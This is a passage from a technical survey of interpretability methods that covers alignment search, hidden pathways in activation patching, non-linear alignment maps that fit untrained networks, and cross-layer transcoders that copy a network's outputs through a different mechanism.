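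The replication shows that a low score for one component can be weak evidence against its involvement. Wu and colleagues found that the position information emerges mainly in the attention block of layer 8, yet every individual head in that block had an IIA of 0%. The two heads whose removal had the largest effect together reached less than 20%. Makelov and colleagues had argued for the logit difference because several components often jointly determine the answer and no single one can change it.

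Patching the whole MLP layer has little effect whether the layer contains two position signals that cancel or plays no part, so the result doesn't settle which is true. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Their random-weight experiment gives another reason to doubt cancellation, since a layer with random weights has not learned to produce two opposing signals. Wu and colleagues could reply that they claim only that the structure exists, not that training put it there. But the existence of a direction that works when patched is not enough to explain how GPT-2 completes names in normal runs.

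### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training, so it cannot exploit the objective. They prove that if the change is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

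effect of the whole = effect of the direction + effect of everything else

Patching a direction can then have more effect than patching the whole MLP only if the rest of the MLP's activation pushes the output the opposite way. In the name-completion experiment, patching the whole MLP scored −8% and patching the direction scored 46.7%, so the rest would contribute about −55%. This figure is rough because GPT-2 is not linear. It suggests that the direction looks powerful because the patch separates it from activity that normally opposes it, not because the direction isolates the position signal more cleanly.

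The usual DAS loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the result at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. On a movie-review task, patching the learned direction moved the answer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, three times as far as patching the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. Even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that both sides of the earlier dispute accept had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%).

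Deeper inside the networks, the DAS patch had a larger effect than the whole-activation patch at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect. The layer-8 MLP fits this pattern. The copying network does not, because patching the suspect direction and patching the whole hidden state both give an output of 5. Comparing the two patches can reveal an inflated effect, but it can miss a direction that matches the whole-state patch while working through a unit that normal runs never use.

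### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

Patching along a dormant direction gives the network an activation that it never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, documents such unnatural activations from DAS, patches that add the average difference between two classes, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from learned features.

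Some patched activations are hard to keep within a network's normal range. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius r around zero, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the circle.

Adding a change δ to an activation h is harmless to many claims about the later computation f if it doesn't affect f's output, meaning that f(h + δ) = f(h) for all the activations concerned. The same change could still invalidate a claim about individual steps inside f.

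Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* when it activates a *hidden pathway*, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive in normal runs but affects the output after the intervention. Their example is a small network that classifies an activation as A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. The researcher subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation, then adds the result to each B activation to try to turn it into an A.

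| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which is never active when the network runs normally. The researcher would wrongly count the first patch's success as evidence about how the network recognises A.

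Grant and colleagues suggest checking a patch by moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of normal A activations. The first patch then fails, which they take as confirmation that it worked through its departure from normal activations. But the second patch also fails, even though it uses only unit 1, as a normal A does. Both patches end up at the midpoint of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A. So a patch can fail this check without using a hidden pathway.

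A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patch gives the answer A in some contexts, but in others the leftover activity in unit 3 changes the answer to a third class, C, which the context alone would not do. A researcher who tested only the contexts that give A would miss the problem.

These definitions make the disagreement about the copying network more precise but don't resolve it. The suspect patch activates the second unit, which is always 0 in normal runs, so it uses a hidden pathway. But the supposedly genuine patch produces (1, 0, 5), and in normal runs the first and third units are always equal. The direction that measures their difference is therefore also inactive in normal runs, and after the patch it contributes 2 of the 5 in the output. The supposedly genuine patch avoids hidden pathways only if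 we count single units as pathways but not arbitrary directions. Makelov and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in GPT-2, where they treat the boundary between an MLP and the residual stream as meaningful. They defend it on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

### Keeping patched activations close to normal ones

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train DAS to produce realistic activations as well as the right answers. For each patch, they collect normal activations on inputs where the algorithm's variables already have the values that the patch should produce. The average of these is the target, and the additional loss is

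L = ½ × (distance from patched activation to target)² − ½ × (cosine similarity between the two)

They multiply L by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. In the copying network, the target for the patch from 5 into 1 is (5, 0, 5). Patching along the suspect direction gives activations about 4.9 away from this target, and patching along (0, 0, 1) gives activations 4 away, while patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 matches it exactly. The loss would therefore favour the direction along which the network's activations normally vary.

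In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving L a small weight brought patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing IIA. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues used a version of L in place of the usual DAS loss. Their measure of how far patched activations depart from normal ones fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from training. However, the loss penalises harmless and pernicious departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

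Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to which successful patches are suspect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the experimenters could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successful patches that relied on a planted pathway. The activations in those patches were, if anything, closer to normal than those in the other successful patches.

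When DAS was trained on a model with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers, rather than at the patched location, cut the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%. But when the experimenters barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, it still produced false successes despite the penalty.

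Experiments with planted pathways show what DAS will do if a convenient pathway exists, but they don't measure how often one exists in an ordinary model. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on later neurons being outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task when DAS could not use the main directions. This check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is abnormal. The patches tested were also to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS because they expected fewer illusions there, so the low rates are weak evidence about directions inside an MLP.

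## Perfect scores on networks that were never trained

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks only for straight directions in a network's activations, but a network could store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the search to use more flexible functions. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, some function will match any algorithm to any network perfectly. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on name completion.

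### What an alignment map does

Sutter and colleagues require the alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables, to be invertible, so that a patch can go through it in both directions:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the layer's activations.
2. Apply the map to both, which gives two lists of new variables, each as long as the original list of activations.
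3. In the base's list, replace the variables that stand for the algorithm's variable with their values from the source.
4. Apply the inverse map to turn the list back into activations, and let the network finish.

They compare three families of maps:

- **Identity maps** leave the activations unchanged, so each variable of the algorithm has to correspond to particular neurons.
- **Linear maps** rotate or reflect the activation space, so a variable can lie along directions that mix many neurons. DAS uses these.
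- **Non-linear maps** can also bend the space. Sutter and colleagues use reversible networks, which are small neural networks whose every step has an exact inverse. A typical step adds a learned function of one half of the numbers to the other half, and subtracting the same function reverses it. Adding layers makes the map more complex.

Choosing a family of maps means assuming something about how networks store information. With identity maps, the assumption is that neurons are the natural units. With linear maps, it is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store information along directions or in flat subspaces. Non-linear maps require very few assumptions.

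*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that illustrates the risk of making very few assumptions. The circuit does a task called hierarchical equality. It receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In this circuit, the variable D2 instead computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. Another variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses it.

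Now define B1 as D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible, and B2 always indicates whether the second pair matches, so B1 and B2 look like the two comparisons in the algorithm. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, and the first pair doesn't match in the source:

| | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with B1 from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

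The output changes to false, as the algorithm predicts. But D1 has no effect on the circuit's output. The output changes only because translating B1 and B2 back into the circuit's variables also changes D2, so the map performs the final comparison instead of the circuit.

### Why some map always works

The proof of the general theorem does something similar for every possible input. Suppose a map turns a layer's activations in the three-digit addition network into two numbers, each of which encodes the entire input. In a normal run, both numbers encode the same input. If we patch the first number from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the resulting pair encodes two different inputs. This never happens in a normal run, so we can design the map to match the pair with any activations that normal runs don't use.

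If the proposed algorithm first adds the first two digits, its prediction is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we pick activations that make the network output 12. If the algorithm's variable is just the first digit, its prediction is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so we build another map that picks activations giving 9. Either way, the map acts as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fitted one small network, and with this construction any number of algorithms can fit the same network.

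The theorem has five assumptions:

1. **It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.** This is true of text and digital images. It matters because no such list can contain all the real numbers, so there are always enough spare values for the map to use.
2. **Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues proved that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. Other networks can lose information, but in the small network they trained for hierarchical equality, they found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million.
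3. **In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.** Language models can violate this because of their large vocabularies, but violations seem to be rare in practice.
4. **The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.** The spare neuron carries a record of earlier values. Large networks easily satisfy this for simple algorithms.
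5. **The network solves the task.** An algorithm that gets the task right has to agree with the network when nobody intervenes, too.

The first four assumptions are plausible for a language model, although the proof treats activations as infinitely precise and computers round them. The fifth excludes untrained networks, so the only evidence about those networks comes from experiments.

### Hierarchical equality

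Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, representing each object with four numbers. The network was right more than 99% of the time. They then tested the algorithm that compares both pairs, for which guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as it did in the original DAS results. That drop would suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there in a usable form. But IIA was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores the comparisons would therefore depend on which family of maps they used.

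On the untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps did worse at first but gradually improved as the network learned the task.

Non-linear maps failed on a different algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three families. Trained on only 1,000 examples, the map got more than 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small for the function it had to learn.

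Measurements of the third layer suggest why this function is hard. The closest activations for inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs with different results were 0.015 apart. The network had almost erased the details of the objects, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. A map of limited size can therefore fail to fit an algorithm even if a perfect map exists in theory.

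### Name completion

The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved throughout training. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. Patching in the variable's value from a sentence where the giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

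Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with those with 31 million and 70 million, which never learned it. With random weights, alignment reached 100% for models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, making the necessary information harder to extract.

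A model that can't do the task can get a perfect score because every trial includes a patch. The map learns to produce patched activations that lead to the required name, and the model's wrong answers in unpatched runs don't lower the score.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The table shows how well each kind of map worked during training.

| Alignment map | IIA during the model's training |
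|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The 8-layer map's score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm, because the score was just as high before training. The complexity of the simplest map that works is more informative, because it fell as the model learned.

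A low score can also mislead. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on five other training runs of this model, they failed to align the algorithm with the model from one run, even though it had learned the task. They suspect that they trained the map badly.

### New sentences, new names

Sutter and colleagues accept the objection that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, they measured the scores above on test inputs not used to train the maps, except for the two training-set figures for the algorithm that copies the first object. The learned maps therefore did generalise to some extent.

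The name-completion test used new sentences but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did fairly well. The perfect scores on untrained models seem to depend on the map learning about particular names. This is good evidence that a harder test can distinguish trained from untrained networks even when the map is non-linear.

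Testing on new inputs doesn't fully answer the objection that the map, rather than the network, computes the algorithm. In hierarchical equality, the objects are random numbers, so the map had no recurring names to learn, yet it still scored over 80% on new inputs with an untrained network. The map had probably learned to compare objects in general. If so, its success on new inputs shows that the map and the network together behave like the algorithm, but not that the network would do so without the map.

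### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish two algorithms when they knew which one the network used. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. There are two natural ways to compute this:

- **And-Or:** check whether the middle pair matches, check whether either outer pair matches, and require both.
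- **And-Or-And:** check whether the first and middle pairs both match, check whether the middle and last pairs both match, and accept either.

They trained one network to use each algorithm by patching the network during training and rewarding the output that the algorithm predicted. The table gives approximate IIAs in the second layer.

| Algorithm the network used | Its IIA, linear map | Rival's IIA, linear map | Rival's IIA, non-linear map |
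|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| And-Or | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, but non-linear maps didn't distinguish it from others. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained networks, because here one algorithm was known to be right. But the result supports linear maps less than it seems to, because the training had forced each network to store the algorithm's variables in particular neurons, where linear maps were bound to find them. A network trained in the ordinary way might store them differently.

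### The dilemma, and an older argument about probes

The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while one who allows any map can confirm any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variables linearly.

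Researchers disagree about how often networks store causal variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of its activation, but they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. A circle doesn't fit in a single direction, but a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.

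The experiments can't settle this without a further assumption. Linear maps did well on name completion only once the model had learned the task, so Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think this model stores the variable linearly, but they say they can't formally justify the inference. When a linear map fails, the variable may be absent or encoded non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can supply part of the answer.

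Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are trained to read a quantity off an activation. A powerful probe can succeed by itself computing the quantity from the information about the input that the activation retains. Researchers proposed correcting for a probe's ability to memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, favouring probes with short descriptions, or training probes without labels. Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on a solution.

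Patching was meant to improve on probing by testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds. But a flexible alignment map, like a probe, can compute a variable that the network didn't. The problem is arguably worse with an alignment map, because the map can also determine how changing the variable affects the output.

### Linear maps can also invent variables

The general theorem doesn't apply when researchers are restricted to linear maps, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that a variable is real. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parasite Features* that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into two classes and another that changes the output. This requires the activations to be sufficiently well separated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

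For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no influence on the verb. The second makes the verb plural if it is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so the second number is always −1. A linear map can define a variable that reads the first number but, when patched, adds the change to both:

| Base | Source | Base activation | Patched activation | Verb |
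|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | Plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) | Singular |

Both results fit the nonsense rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A one-dimensional rotation is more limited because it has to read and write along the same direction. The best direction is halfway between those of the two numbers. Patching along it from a feminine sentence into a masculine one raises the second number only from −1 to 0, just short of what a plural verb requires.

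The experiments found this nonsense rule in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had some effect, but the results were much stronger when the map could also stretch and skew two of the rotated variables. The same small extension aligned a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed.

A researcher would probably dismiss the gender rule, but a carry variable is plausible. The experimenters removed both dimensions to check whether the model used it. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is very small, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. More direct evidence that the variable is spurious is that similar maps could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other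 than 10, which carrying the one would never do.

*Parasite Features* also describes how to recognise such cases by moving activations within the two dimensions that the map found. With the nonsense rule and the carry variable, moving an activation to the other class's normal position left the answer unchanged, and only unusual positions changed it. With a genuine variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, the same move changed the verb. The argument still relies on two directions being "causally independent", a term the paper does not fully define.

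### Replies and proposed limits

Geiger and colleagues, who are among the main proponents of causal abstraction, accept the theorem. They place it in a tradition of "triviality arguments" by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues still think the loose definition is useful, because a perfect map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such map gives a good explanation.

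In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do on untested inputs. If a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces because she has learned the general algorithm, she should also be able to do it with arrows. They expect such predictions to succeed when a map reflects how the system works and to fail when someone contrived the map to fit. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a question about prices in another currency.

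The test with new names supports this reply, because the map for the untrained model failed it. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way, since the map for hierarchical equality still passed when tested on new random numbers. Geiger and colleagues also note that the contrived maps were very hard to learn, even with reversible networks. This was the case for the algorithm that copies the first object, but on name completion the reversible networks learned maps that scored 100%.

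Two papers propose limits on the map itself. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance by keeping some of the network's activations and leaving them unchanged. The map then can't learn to compute the algorithm itself, but it also can't isolate a variable that the network spreads across many neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that can't lengthen activation vectors, which limits how much they can amplify a weak signal.

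The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the constraints should come from linguistic theory. Such constraints would rule out the gender rule, since English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender, but they wouldn't help with the carry variable.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) allows each low-level variable to belong to only one high-level variable, penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and includes interventions that change several variables at once. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass these tests, and leaves how to reward simplicity to future work.

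## Replacement models that reach the same output by another mechanism

A *replacement model* adds much more learned computation to the network being explained than an alignment map does. Researchers train a more readable model to imitate some of the network's parts, substitute it for those parts, and study the result. They hope that the result works by the same steps as the network, but the training rewards only accurate imitation with few active units. In two small examples where the network's mechanism is known, the trained replacement used a different one.

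### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers usually replace the MLP layers, whose neurons often respond to many unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a wider layer trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Only a few of its units, called *features*, are active on any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to find circuits, whereas earlier work had used sparse autoencoders, whose features describe what an activation contains. To trace how one sparse autoencoder feature leads to another, a researcher has to go through many neurons. A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so its direct connection to a later feature is given by a single weight.

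A *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, lets each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at the AI company Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. For each layer n,

features(n) = JumpReLU(E(n) × residual stream at layer n)

predicted MLP output(n) = sum over layers k ≤ n of D(k→n) × features(k)

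where E and D are learned weights and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The aim is to simplify the circuits. Networks often carry the same information through many layers, and a set of per-layer transcoders needs a new feature for it at each layer, while a CLT may need only one.

Researchers usually report three measures of a transcoder. *Reconstruction error* is the gap between the predicted and actual MLP outputs. *Sparsity*, or L0, is the average number of active features per token. *Output match* is how often the replacement model and the original agree on the most probable next token. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. When this CLT replaced every MLP, the model's output matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since they were limited to cases where the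 original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the largest CLT had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

### Attribution graphs

A replacement that disagrees with the network on half of these prompts is unreliable for studying any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They add the CLT's exact errors on that prompt back at each layer, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the network's output on that prompt exactly, regardless of what its features compute, so this match is not evidence about the mechanism.

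The researchers draw an *attribution graph* from the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, so a feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

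Two scores measure how much of a graph its features account for. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the tokens to the output that passes only through features and not through error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. Both scores describe the replacement model and involve no intervention on the original.

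### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the network to test whether it uses the steps in a graph. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size paths stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of 95 and ends as 9 + 9 would. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

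They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. They then made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The largest CLTs did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, although they had lower reconstruction error.

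Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. If feature A writes along the direction that feature B reads, suppressing A will reduce B, because the experimenter has directly changed B's input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative prediction is that the fall in B will affect C. In their case studies, they usually changed groups of features together, often by large amounts, and chose the layers where the change had the most effect.

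Even so, these tests are more informative than checking whether outputs match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers suppressed a Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, after which the original model answered "Sacramento". A replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that the original model does not show.

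### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case where a transcoder invents a mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Most of the training inputs are random, with many of the numbers set to 0. A transcoder trained on these alone learns almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p as a whole and writes p as its output. The original has no such neuron and treats p like any other input.

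The sparsity penalty favours the memorisation feature because it reproduces the output on p by itself, while the network's own method needs three active features, one for each 1 in p. Training also adjusted the transcoder's three ordinary features so that they stayed inactive on p. Memorisation features appeared only when the training data repeated a point and training penalised active features. Whether they appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

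With convenient numbers, the memorisation feature might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write the result to all three positions. If no other feature responds, reducing the first number has the following effect:

| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder matches the network's outputs perfectly on the repeated point but produces them by a different mechanism. A researcher who saw this feature in an attribution graph would conclude that the network had memorised p. Real networks memorise some of their training data, so the feature would not look suspicious.

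### Matching Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two layers respond to small changes. A layer's *Jacobian* at a given input is a table of how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. For the first three numbers at p, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorisation feature's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty to the training loss for the squared difference:

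‖J(network) − J(transcoder)‖²

In this example the penalty is 6, although the reconstruction error at p is 0. Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation in a large model, so Olah compares the two layers' responses to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

Adding the penalty removed the memorisation feature, but the three ordinary features remained slightly rotated from the network's own. Olah describes two further problems. A transcoder can artificially improve its match to the network's Jacobian by learning barely active features with large weights, because these change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to some sparsity penalties. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, its Jacobian will contain faint traces of those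 other things, and a readable replacement should leave them out.

A Jacobian also describes only very small changes, so matching it at the training points doesn't guarantee the right response to a large intervention. Olah presents the work as preliminary and claims to have solved the problem only in some toy cases.

### A two-step circuit rebuilt in one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to compute

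(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

with each input equal to 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. A CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, each trained on all 16 inputs, both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoders learned the two steps, but the CLT activated no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features read a, b, c and d and wrote the final answer directly.

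Only four features are needed for this answer, one for each input where both pairs differ. The formula

i = sum over the four choices of sign of ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

gives the right result on all 16 inputs. The CLT learned similar features for the four true cases, along with four others that correct the intermediate values when a pair is equal.

An intervention on the intermediate units shows the difference. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both e and g are 1. Deleting e has these effects:

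| | e | g | Network's output | Output implied by the CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| e deleted | 0 | 1 | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | 1 |

In the CLT's circuit nothing reads e, so deleting it should not matter. In the network the second step needs it.

A commenter on the study suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, where the CLT's output should differ from the network's. That could work for the trained CLT, whose exact weights depend on the training. But the one-step formula above equals the network's output for all values of a, b, c and d between −1 and 1, so no input in that range would distinguish them. For the same reason, Jacobian matching from the four inputs to the final output would not detect the problem. Comparing the second layer's Jacobian would, because a small change in e changes i in the network but not in the CLT. Whether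 an explanation with no output errors can still be unfaithful is disputed.

This circuit could also pass the standard tests of an attribution graph. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the error nodes contribute nothing, and its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. Perturbing one of the CLT's own features could seem to confirm the graph. On this input, the active feature writes the values of e and g as well as the answer. If a researcher removes what it writes to the first layer of the real network, e and g disappear and the output falls to 0. The feature would appear to produce the answer as the graph shows, although the effect went through a step the graph omits. To detect the omission, the researcher has to intervene on something the CLT left out.

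*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) makes the kind of inference that this example calls into question. It failed to find a certain type of circuit in a small language model and ruled out poor transcoder quality as the reason, because the replacement model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The match shows that the replacement model usually reproduces the original's outputs, but the CLT in the toy network reproduced them perfectly and still had no features for the second step.

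### Why the loss favours the shortcut

Once a CLT feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later layers costs very little. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for an active feature is proportional to

tanh(c × activation × length of all its output weights joined into one list)

where c is a constant. Consider a feature that writes with length 1 to each of two layers. The joined list has length √2, or 1.41. If c × activation is 1, the penalty is tanh(1.41) = 0.89, while two separate features would cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. Some other CLTs simply limit the number of active features, in which case the extra outputs are free.

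Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length for each layer separately and adding the results, which gives 2 in the example. They expect this to penalize one feature that writes to two layers as much as two features. However, if the sum stays inside the tanh, the penalty rises only to tanh(2) = 0.96, well below the 1.52 for two features. This may partly explain why Jakob Hansen saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers when he tried the change on CLTs for the Qwen 3 language models. He also found the new penalty harder to tune.

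The replacement model also needs enough features to implement a shortcut. In the toy network, the one-step method needs four features, but with ten pairs instead of two it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each way all the pairs can differ. The two-step method would need only 21 units for ten pairs. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for many computations in a real language model.

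### Evidence from language models

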